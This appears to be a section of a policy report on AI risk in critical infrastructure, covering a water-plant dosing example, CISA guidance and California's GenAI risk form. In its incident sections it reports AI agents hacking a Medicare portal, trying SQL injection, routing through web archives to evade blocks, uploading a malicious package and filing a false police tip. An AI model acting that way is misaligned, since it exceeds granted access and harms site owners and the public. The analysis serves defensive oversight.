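The library still holds a manual for a weaker solution (40 grams per litre) that the plant stopped using years ago. The assistant uses that strength and answers 50 litres. Its arithmetic is correct, and it can cite a genuine page, but 50 litres of the current solution would give the water 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, two and a half times the intended amount.

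| Stage | Check that could stop the error | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers | The operator opens the cited manual and sees that it covers the old solution | The citation looks convincing, so the operator doesn't open it |
| The operator prepares the change | A colleague recalculates the ratio from the label on the chemical tank | The colleague reuses the assistant's figure for the strength |
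| The operator enters the ratio | The controller rejects values above a limit | Engineers set a high limit to allow for unusually dirty water |
| The pump adds the solution | The pump cannot deliver that much | A pump with a maximum of 40 litres still doubles the dose |
| The treated water passes a sensor | The sensor triggers an alarm or stops the pump | The sensor is faulty, or the operator ignores the alarm |
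| The water waits in a storage tank | A technician tests a sample before the water leaves | The next test is due after customers have started drinking it |

The sensor and the sample test measure the water itself, so an error in the manual does not affect them. Asking the same assistant again would add little, because it might well find the same page. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

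Some checks catch errors in only one direction. If the assistant had assumed a solution of 200 grams per litre, it would have answered 10 litres, and the water would have received half the chlorine it needed. Neither the pump's maximum nor a controller limit that catches only high values would have prevented this underdose.

The first two checks disappear if the assistant sends its answer straight to another program. The agencies warn that AI can link actions more tightly, which increases the risk that one failure sets off others. They add that where AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

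### Reliance, alarms and lost skills

The operator is more likely to check the manual in the assistant's first week than after a year of correct answers, because by then checking will have seemed a waste of time hundreds of times. The agencies warn that people who rely too heavily on AI pay less attention to the plant and can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it.

Past accuracy can also be a poor guide when conditions change. A model that learned to predict chlorine demand from years of river water data may become less accurate when the plant switches to a well. The agencies call this model drift. Operators may not notice it straight away because the predictions look the same as before.

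Too many warnings can be as dangerous as too few. Suppose an AI system checks a pump every ten minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks. It makes 52,560 checks a year, so it produces about 526 false alarms. If the pump develops two real faults in that time and the system detects both, only one alarm in 264 is real. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave about 26 false alarms for every real one.

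Staff who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing wrong tend to stop investigating, which is known as alarm fatigue. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say that false alarms can also cause unnecessary shutdowns, and that they distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes. The agencies advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, because an error rate alone can be misleading.

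Losing manual skills can leave staff unable to run a plant by hand, and it also makes wrong answers harder to spot. An operator who calculates doses every week would probably see at once that 50 litres is too much, but one who has let the assistant do it for three years might not. New staff may never learn the calculation.

The agencies present these effects as risks to plan for and do not estimate how often they occur. How much they matter at a particular plant depends partly on staffing. A large utility may have several people who can recognise a bad number, but a small one may have only one operator on duty.

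### Why language models should not make safety decisions

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or an explosion.

Their main reason is that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own. Language models can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false information. The assistant's error came from an outdated manual, but a model can also invent a solution strength that appears in no document.

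Other parts of the guidance add to the case:

- Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. An engineer who tests a model's response to high pressure cannot assume it will respond the same way next time.
- It is often hard to tell why a model gave an answer, which makes errors harder to diagnose and correct. The agencies regard it as an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.
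- AI systems may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements.
- They may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure has to satisfy.

Models have become more accurate since the agencies published this judgement, which somewhat weakens the argument about reliability but has little effect on the others. If a conventional safety system shuts a valve whenever pressure passes a fixed value, an engineer can test that rule directly. A language model would still be much harder to test, even if it were right more often.

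The agencies accept some uses of AI in a plant, such as systems that recommend maintenance. They suggest putting these recommendations through the operator's existing process for approving changes, and they advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved.

The line between advice and a decision is less clear in practice. The water agency's assistant answered a question, and the operator decided what to enter. But if the operator enters every number the assistant provides, the assistant is in effect choosing the dose. An agency could therefore formally comply with the rule while letting a language model make a safety decision.

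### The disputed Minab strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The school strike is one of the deadliest incidents that people have blamed on AI, but investigators have not settled how much reliance on AI contributed to it.

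Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but it is not known whether Claude played any role in this strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether it had and said that a human makes the final decision. That person could still rely too heavily on the AI and approve a target without checking it properly. Outdated intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI.

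### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for a statistic, although nobody had asked it to do any security testing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the agent was trying to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

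The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It gained access between about 4 a.m. and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament.

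OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had submitted commands through the portal's public pages and got the server to run them. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

Accounts differ on whether the agent obtained any credentials. OpenAI told Services Australia by email in September that it had found no evidence of this. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI said the agent had used its access to obtain some. OpenAI may have revised its findings, or the report may be wrong. The difference matters because a working credential could have let the agent into another system.

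Two safeguards failed, because OpenAI had given an internal model live internet access without the full protections of its public products, and the portal executed commands from a member of the public. The portal's separation from other systems limited the possible damage. The Australian government said the portal was not connected to the systems that handle Medicare claims, payments and personal information. It is unknown whether the agent would have gone further if it could have.

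Nobody noticed the incident for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia about a month later. EconoTimes reports that the review followed a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

It did so on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. An attacker who had found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime.

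The Queenslander's *'Unacceptable': OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) reports that the government knew of three other systems the agent might have affected. They belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and to departments in New South Wales and Victoria. The published accounts confirm only the break-in at the Medicare portal.

### Failed attempts on other public websites

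Researchers working with Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found traces of similar activity in public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents using a security service that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. An agent that could not reach a website directly could have the service open it. A rule that limits an agent to approved websites can therefore fail if one of them will fetch pages from anywhere.

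The records include cases in which agents escalated their methods. On 6 March, one agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics by requesting the data directly, then by using a service that converts web pages to text, and finally by packing a custom program into a web address. In May and June, agents went further and tried to exploit security flaws at three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

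That attempt took place on 20 and 21 June, after the break-in at the Medicare portal, so it was probably not the failed attempt that came before the break-in. The agents may have returned to the institute, or a different group may have been working on a similar question. Cable and colleagues saw no evidence that any of the three attempts succeeded, but noted that the public records are incomplete.

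*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two more cases. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools, an average of more than two per second over the day. The agents sent many of these requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can retrieve pages for its users.

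One of the requests was a basic SQL injection, which failed. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had submitted a series of unusual values in place of a state's number. The department said it had observed no impact on its services. It learned of the attempt only when the researchers reported it on 25 September, 100 days later.

The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four southern states. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI finds information on the web. That suggests the agents were working on an ordinary research task and being graded on their answers. If grading rewards only the right answer, an agent has little reason to stop when a website blocks access to it. Cable and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with agents having learned this behaviour over one or more training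 runs, but does not prove that they did.

In the Canadian case, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The requests were connected with a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attacks, all of which apparently failed. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Canadian officials also found no sign of compromise.

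It is less certain who ran the agents in some cases than in others.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | 19 June | Agent got in | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | No evidence of success | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No evidence of success | Confirmed by OpenAI |
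| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | No evidence of success | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Failed | Reported, with supporting evidence |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Apparently failed | Uncertain |

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three attempts in the first Transluce study, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) names OpenAI's models in the Department of Education case. More than 10,000 of the requests in that case also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI, though anybody can add a tag to a request. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts on the Canadian archive to OpenAI, although the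 methods resemble those of its agents.

The same study found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on many other US government websites, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and state agencies in California, Texas and New York. Some of this activity broke the sites' rules. It found no case in these records in which agents obtained non-public information.

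### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In this case the models did have instructions to hack, but only inside what they were told was a simulation. The safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test network. EconoTimes reports that the network was connected to the internet by mistake.

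In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The LiteLLM malware spread from the same kind of repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

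On 9 October, Anthropic published a second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covering other evaluations and its internal use of Claude. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

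In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a live internet connection to submit a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and there is no sign that it misled an investigation. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The Philadelphia case involved both an unauthorised action and a false output. A more plausible tip might have passed the spam check and taken up detectives' time, or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police had no contract with Anthropic and had not chosen to use Claude, so a review of their own AI systems would not have found the risk.

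Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI blocked it in the research environments involved in the Australian incident. Both companies' disclosures mainly concern models under test or in internal use, so they are weak evidence of how often a finished product in a government office would behave this way. But an agency's own agent could do more damage if it misbehaved. OpenAI's agent had to break into the Medicare portal from the public internet, whereas the water agency's assistant already has an account that can edit maintenance orders.

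## How California's GenAI risk assessment rates exposure

A California state agency that wanted an assistant like the water agency's would first have to rate the assistant's risk on SIMM 5305-F, the risk assessment form in the Statewide Information Management Manual, which holds the state's technology standards. The rating determines which safeguards the agency must have, and often whether anyone outside the agency examines the system.

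The California Department of Technology issued the form in January 2024 and revised it heavily in February 2025, adding sections on data types and safeguards. The August 2025 version is still the latest in the department's *SIMM 5300*, an index with updates up to June 2026. The form's revision history lists only one change in August, a new section on labour relations, but the wording of the rating table also differs. The February version gave the top rating to systems involved in decisions that "could affect public safety". The August version gives it to systems that support decisions that "impact" public safety, which an official could read more narrowly.

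### Who completes the form and who reviews it

The requirement covers new purchases, renewals, systems built in-house and tools an agency acquired before the form existed. It also covers free products that interact with state data, including plug-ins and browser extensions. An AI office suite like the one the Vercel employee signed up for would need an assessment, but the agency could assess it only if someone in charge knew about it. Officials don't need to complete the form for a free chatbot if nobody enters state data, or for AI-written results in a search engine.

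The chief information officer completes Part 1, which includes the vendor, product and model version, the work the system will support, the safeguards, and any features the agency will disable. The information security officer rates how much harm a security failure could cause, and both officials sign.

If the overall rating is Low, the assessment ends there. A Moderate or High rating leads to Part 2, which contains 20 minimum safeguards and questions about transparency, human oversight and fairness. Two more officials, the agency information officer and the agency information security officer, sign it.

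The form instructs agencies to send completed assessments to the department at every risk level. On 30 June 2026, the department set a different procedure for purchases through a new group of pre-negotiated statewide contracts. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out what happens at each level:

- **Low:** The agency keeps the assessment on file, does not send it to the department, and may go ahead with the purchase.
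- **Moderate:** The agency submits the assessment and waits for the department's review. The department may ask for a consultation.
- **High:** The agency submits the assessment, and a consultation is mandatory.

The contracts are meant for low-risk office tools, so the department will presumably never see the assessments for most purchases made through them. These rules apply only to state bodies directly under the governor. The department merely encourages other state bodies and local governments to assess the risks, so a city that runs its own waterworks could buy an AI assistant through these contracts without completing the form.

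### How the rating works

Part of the rating comes from FIPS 199, a US federal standard that rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. For the water agency's assistant, a loss of confidentiality could mean an outsider obtains the PLC diagrams. A loss of integrity could mean someone alters the chlorine dose in a work order. A loss of availability could mean engineers cannot search their manuals during a breakdown.

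The form describes a low impact as "limited", a moderate one as "serious" and a high one as "severe or catastrophic". The security officer rates each kind of loss separately and then gives an overall level. The instructions are to consider all the data involved, including prompts, outputs, data sources and training data, and to use the most severe result.

Officials then compare the system with a table of data types and uses. The table below condenses it.

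| Level | FIPS 199 impact | Data type | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Personal or confidential data; data and activities that support decisions affecting public safety | Processing network diagrams; informing safety decisions, such as water treatment ratios |
| Moderate | Serious | Data that lead to decisions in public programmes, or that support decisions without an expert check; data and activities involving mission-critical, state-critical, critical infrastructure or public-facing systems | Coding assistants, chatbots, legal or tax advice, handling mission-critical systems |
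| Low | Limited | Non-confidential data that support no decisions, or only decisions for which an expert has verified the source | Network monitoring, spam filters, translation, summaries |

The highest of the three categories sets the overall rating:

overall rating = max(FIPS 199 impact, data type, use case)

The form illustrates the rule with a system that has a low FIPS 199 impact, counts as "Mission Related" (moderate) and processes confidential data (high). Its overall rating is High. Averaging the three ratings would have given Moderate, because the lower ratings would have offset the high one.

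The same rule rates many systems High. The form's list of personal information includes names and telephone numbers, so a calendar assistant that stores staff contact details would rate High, the same as a system that advises on chlorine doses. The form has no higher level to separate the two. A tool that handles a mission-critical system rates only Moderate unless its data or its FIPS 199 impact raises the rating.

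Officials who look only at the table's examples of use could also rate a system too low. The table lists packet inspection, which examines network traffic, as Low. But a packet inspection tool would normally process information about ports and protocols, which the table counts as confidential and therefore High. An official who checks all three columns and applies the highest-category rule would correctly rate the tool High.

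### Risks to critical infrastructure

The form's list of sample risks includes two that describe an escalation path to critical systems. In one, an agency hosts an AI tool in an environment with insufficient safeguards, which exposes mission, state or critical infrastructure. The assistant's server at the water agency would be an example if it were poorly protected but could connect to important systems.

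The California Department of Technology suggests four mitigations for this risk:

- Agencies should match the safeguards to the criticality of the system. If a mission-critical web application has moderate safeguards, its development environment needs them too.
- They should segment the network, meaning divide it into zones with controlled traffic between them, so that low, moderate and high systems each sit in a zone with matching safeguards.
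- They should adopt zero trust, an approach that verifies each access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This applies to every interaction with critical infrastructure, whether a person or an AI system starts it.
- They should log and monitor what the AI does in mission-critical systems, and audit interactions that involve sensitive settings or system design.

The other risk comes from plug-ins, extensions and programming interfaces that are out of date or unknown. They can expose the development environment and, through it, mission, state or critical infrastructure. The suggested mitigations are a policy for managing vulnerabilities, procedures for installing updates, and vetting of suppliers and data sources, including their terms and privacy policies. Agencies should use only reputable plug-ins that they have tested for their own needs. They should also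 monitor for unauthorised plug-ins and outdated components, including the model itself.

This description fits an old, forgotten plug-in better than it fits the LiteLLM compromise, in which the malicious versions were the newest releases of a well-known project.

Another entry covers a development server with weaker safeguards than the system it supports. For that case, the department recommends removing sensitive data from development environments and restricting the model's access to network resources, internal services and APIs. Elsewhere, it recommends controlling the model's privileges on other systems and treating the model "as any other user".

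The form never uses the term "prompt injection". It does recommend a defence against it, which is to separate outside content from users' prompts and limit the influence of untrusted content, but it lists this advice under the risk that malicious people will manipulate a model's training data. Another entry warns that "crafty inputs" can train the model behind a chatbot. An official who knew about prompt injection only from these entries could easily conclude that the danger lies in how the vendor trains the model, but the contractor's pump report in the earlier example took control of the assistant without any training.

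All of these are samples that agencies must adapt to their own systems. The mandatory safeguards are in Part 2.

### The minimum safeguards in Part 2

Many of the 20 minimum safeguards concern matters such as copyright, data brokers and surveillance. These bear most directly on escalation paths:

- A person verifies that the system's output is accurate.
- Services do not depend on the system, so the state can provide them at the same level if it fails or gives wrong results.
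- A state-owned identity system manages the tool's user accounts.
- The agency protects the data the tool uses from exposure to the internet.
- Remote access requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone.
- The agency follows the state's security settings for NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalogue of security controls.
- Data, hardware and software, including essential software from other companies, follow a zero-trust design.

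The form cites "NIST 800-27" for zero trust. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the federal publication on zero-trust architecture is number 800-207.

The item on user accounts covers the people who log in to the tool, and no separate item covers the accounts the tool uses to log in to other systems, such as the assistant's service account at the water agency. The general requirements for zero trust and security controls might still lead a careful agency to examine that account.

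Part 2 also requires officials to explain how people can audit the system and whether its logs will work with the agency's security monitoring software. They must state whether the system's decisions will affect public safety, with water pollution measurements as the example. The public safety question appears under "Ensuring Equity", where a plant engineer might not look for it.

An official can answer "No" or "N/A" to any of the minimum safeguards, but the instructions require the system to meet all of them. The department and the agency discuss compliance during the consultation.

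### Rating two versions of the water agency's assistant

Suppose the water agency considers a version of its assistant that advises operators on chlorine ratios. This version reads only published manuals and has no connectors, so it cannot change anything in another system.

The confidentiality impact is low because the manuals are public. The availability impact is also low if operators can calculate the ratio themselves. But the integrity impact is high, since a falsified ratio could make many people ill. The advice supports decisions that affect public safety, which is a High data type, and the form lists water treatment ratios as an example of a High use. The integrity impact, the data type or the use would be enough on its own to make the overall rating High.

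That is a sensible result, as the earlier example of the outdated manual shows.

Suppose a different version summarises published equipment manuals and gives no advice on treatment. Its vendor has also installed a connector to the plant's supervisory control system for a planned feature that would adjust pump speeds, and the connector's account already works. Three officials could rate this version differently.

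| Category | Official A rates only what staff do with it | Official B also counts the connector as involving critical infrastructure | Official C also rates what the connector could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 impact | Low | Low | High |
| Data type | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Use case | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Overall | Low | Moderate | High |

Official C is right, because an attacker who took over this assistant could change pump speeds, while one who took over the ratio adviser would still have to get an operator to act on a false answer. But Official A can still defend a Low rating by citing the public manuals, the summaries and an expert who checks them. Official A might have reached Moderate just by calling the tool a chatbot, because the table lists internal chatbots as Moderate and summarisation tools as Low.

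### Does the form measure reach?

The disagreement arises because the form rates a tool's data and use more directly than the systems it can reach. The form does not require officials to list the accounts a tool holds, the systems it connects to or the changes it can make there. They must state whether the tool is "being used for" mission-critical applications or processes, and Official A could truthfully answer no. The instructions for the FIPS 199 rating list kinds of data, such as prompts and outputs, but not connected systems.

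A good reply to this objection is that the rating table bases the FIPS 199 impact on the nature and sensitivity of "the affected systems or information". A plant that an attacker could disrupt through the assistant is an affected system, so Official C has applied the table as written. The "Mission Related" entry also covers activities as well as data, and the section on critical infrastructure recommends verifying every interaction with such infrastructure.

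The reply shows that officials can account for a system's reach, but they may not do so, because they have to notice the connector before they can rate what it could do. Official A missed it despite filling in every field honestly.

A mistaken rating can then weaken protection, because the department recommends matching safeguards and network zones to a system's level. The agency might put the assistant in a lightly protected zone even though the assistant has a working login to the plant.

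The department could fix much of this by adding one question to Part 1 about which systems the tool's accounts can read or change. The security officer would then base the FIPS 199 rating on the most critical of those systems. The second assistant would be rated High no matter which official completed the form.

The list would need a limit, because if officials counted every possible path through a well-connected agency, nearly every tool would rate High and the rating wouldn't help them set priorities. Counting only the systems a tool can access directly would be manageable and would include the connector in this example, but it would miss longer paths, such as one that runs through a password in an old work order.

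The form also has no estimate of likelihood. A tool that reads email from strangers and one that reads only the agency's own manuals could get the same rating, even though an outsider could attack the first much more easily.

### Self-assessment and confidentiality

Agencies rate their own systems. This draws on their staff's knowledge of what a plant does and which work depends on it, and the department could not investigate every minor tool, such as a grammar checker. But officials who want a tool have a reason to rate it Low, because a Low rating lets them skip Part 2 and any consultation. Requiring the security officer's signature helps if the officer is willing to disagree with the chief information officer.

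The department reserves the right to audit Low ratings when the actual risk may be higher. For purchases under the new statewide contracts, agencies keep the assessments in their own files, so the department would have to find those ratings before it could audit them.

Part 1 also contains a scale for safeguards, ranging from "Not Identified" to "Fully Identified". An agency can choose the top level once it has identified and documented all its safeguards for implementation. The scale therefore measures planning, and an agency could select "Fully Identified" for an assistant before anyone had set up its network restrictions.

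Completed forms are confidential and may be exempt from disclosure under state public records law. This is reasonable, because a form describing an agency's safeguards and their gaps would help an attacker. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether agencies rate similar systems consistently, or how often officials overlook a connector. The department could publish the number of systems at each level without revealing any agency's weaknesses.

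The California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual (SAM)* lists a requirement to keep an inventory of high-risk generative AI for annual reports to the legislature. If an agency wrongly rates a system Low, that system would presumably be missing from the inventory. State policy also requires agencies to run early trials in the department's "sandbox", an isolated test environment, which should keep some experiments off poorly protected development servers.

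### When a system changes

An agency must submit a new form if it enables generative AI features beyond those it described. If the water agency later switched on the pump-speed feature, it would have to reassess the assistant. Renewing the product would also require a reassessment.

But a tool can become more dangerous without clearly gaining a new AI feature. An administrator might give the assistant's user group access to another database, an engineer might add PLC diagrams to a library that previously held only public manuals, or a vendor might replace the model with a newer one.

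Part 2 partly covers this by requiring system owners to explain how they will check that the risk level has not changed. Its examples include changes to use, data, privacy and cost, but not changes to permissions or connections. The PLC diagrams would count as a change to data. Owners of systems rated Low do not answer this question, and the form sets no regular date for reviewing those systems between renewals.

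### The shorter form for office tools

In October 2025, the California Department of Technology announced SIMM 150, a simpler assessment for common low-risk uses. According to its notice, *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), SIMM 150 reduces the work of completing SIMM 5305-F by letting officials choose from pre-filled categories, such as summarising documents or correcting grammar. The notice allowed an agency to proceed with a purchase as soon as it had submitted the form.

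The shorter form, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), may be used only for public information and only if every part of the rating is Low. It excludes automated decision systems and anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare. The assistant that advises on chlorine ratios would clearly not qualify, but Official A might think the manual summariser did.

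Some of its safeguards are stricter than those in the longer form. If a tool retrieves live web content, the agency must restrict it to California government sites. The department also suggests turning off automatic reading of messages in tools that help with email. These settings make it much harder for an outsider to feed text to the model, and the rule on public information means an attacker would find little sensitive data to steal. An assistant with these safeguards would avoid most of the conditions that made EchoLeak possible.

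They do less to limit what a tool can change. The shorter form suggests restricting calendar assistants to authorised data but, like SIMM 5305-F, has no question asking for a list of connected systems. An official who overlooked the pump connector could complete the form without finding the mistake.

### State law and executive orders

SIMM 5305-F implements a September 2023 executive order, N-12-23, on the state's use of generative AI. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01*, which introduced the February 2025 revision, also cites Senate Bill 896, the Generative AI Accountability Act of 2024.

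Section 11549.65 of California's Government Code (Counsel Stack, *California § 11549.65*, 2024) requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyse, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. A statewide analysis could reveal risks that no single agency could find alone. For instance, it could show that one AI vendor holds working connections to dozens of water plants, while each plant's own assessment would show only its own connection.

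The words "as appropriate" give the office considerable discretion. The reference list in SIMM 5305-F does not direct officials completing the form to an infrastructure analysis under this section. The office may have produced one and kept it confidential, which it would have good reason to do.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another order, N-5-26, on 30 March 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order directs state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Vendors would have to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A vendor could meet all of these requirements even if its customer gave an AI assistant far too much access to a plant.

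Other parts of N-5-26 are more relevant to escalation paths. It calls for giving state employees access to AI tools vetted for privacy and cybersecurity, which could reduce the number of unapproved products connected to work accounts. It also calls for a toolkit to help agencies hold less data, so a compromised assistant would have less to leak.

Most of the order's deadlines fell on 28 July 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. It is unclear what the departments delivered. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) listed several results of the 2023 order, including purchasing guidelines and pilot projects, but described only the aims of N-5-26.

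N-9-26 led to the November proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which include mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The proposals concern the companies that develop AI models, not the permissions agencies give to the tools they buy.

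## What national and international frameworks ask

California's form doesn't require officials to list the systems an AI tool can reach or to estimate how likely an attack is. Several national and international frameworks cover one or both of these points, but many of them are voluntary and some are still drafts. Five questions are useful for comparing them:

- Must an organisation find out what the AI can reach?
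- Must it estimate how likely a harm is, as well as how severe?
- Does the framework cover vendors?
- Must the organisation reassess the AI later?
- Is the framework binding?

Breaches like Drift's are the reason to ask about vendors, and access that grows after launch is the reason to ask about reassessment.

### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries set out four principles for infrastructure operators:

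- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn its particular risks, train their staff and check that developers built the system securely.
- **Consider whether to use AI in OT.** This includes the business case, the protection of plant data, the role of vendors and the difficulty of connecting AI to old equipment.
- **Establish governance and assurance.** Operators should assign responsibilities, test systems outside the live plant and fit AI into their existing security processes.
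- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** People remain responsible for safety, and the plant should be able to keep running if the AI fails.

The agencies advise operators considering AI to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs. Deciding whether to use AI may prevent more harm than any later step, because an attacker can't reach the plant through a system the operator never installed.

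The guidance also contains a table of ten risks and their possible effects on a plant. The entry on cybersecurity comes closest to describing an escalation path. It covers attackers who manipulate an AI system's data, model or software, and names prompt injection. The possible effects include "network/OT compromise" and "cascading compromise", in which one compromised system leads to others.

The table links the start of a path to its end but leaves out the steps between them. At the water agency, those steps would include the service account and the connector to the maintenance system. Operators have to find these steps themselves, with help from other parts of the guidance. CISA and its partners recommend that operators inventory AI components and any other components that rely on them. They also recommend that operators approve an AI system's new connections as they would those of any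 other plant equipment. An operator who followed this advice would probably find the pump connector that Official A overlooked when completing California's form.

The guidance defines AI risk as the probability of a harmful event combined with the size of its consequences, but the table has no column for probability, and the agencies provide no scale for estimating it. An operator could assess all ten risks and still not know which to address first.

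The advice on vendors is much more specific. Operators should negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain what AI features a product has, how the AI is built in and where its models run. Vendors should also warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator, not the vendor, should control whether AI features are on. These terms would help when a replacement controller arrives with AI the operator didn't ask for, although a small utility may have little power to negotiate them.

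Operators should also carry out regular audits and risk assessments, or obtain proof that the vendor does. The guidance is voluntary and sets no interval for these checks. The agencies say current international AI standards mostly suit IT, so operators will find few that fit.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners sort the risks of AI agents into five categories. They illustrate each category with a fictional example, and four of those examples appeared in earlier sections.

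| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | The purchasing agent that approves an attacker's payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | The support agent that checks permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way that nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The update agent that deletes firewall logs |
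| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | A group of agents that overloads itself and then trusts a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system acted as it did | A wrong payment that passed through several agents |

The structural example begins with a small software flaw rather than an attacker. Some agents plan the work, some retrieve information and some carry out tasks. The flaw is in the software that coordinates them, and it makes them keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then produce false output, which other agents accept as true.

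In this scenario, one agent selects an outside tool that is malicious or badly configured. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. Because the agents trust each other, false information spreads and sensitive documents become accessible.

An accident has turned into a security breach, and a review of each agent separately might have found nothing seriously wrong. The agencies therefore recommend methods that examine the whole system, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts using this method start with the losses they want to prevent and work out how interactions between people, software and equipment could cause them. For the water agency, an analyst might start with unsafe water and work back to the maintenance order, the assistant and the library. The example is fictional and doesn't show how often such a chain of failures would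 happen.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. If organisations followed this advice, many escalation paths would not exist. But the agencies begin the same document by observing that agents already support mission-critical work, so some organisations have evidently gone beyond this advice.

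The advice also depends on what counts as a low-risk task. The water agency's assistant uses an account that can edit treatment orders even when it is only finding a pump manual, which sounds low-risk.

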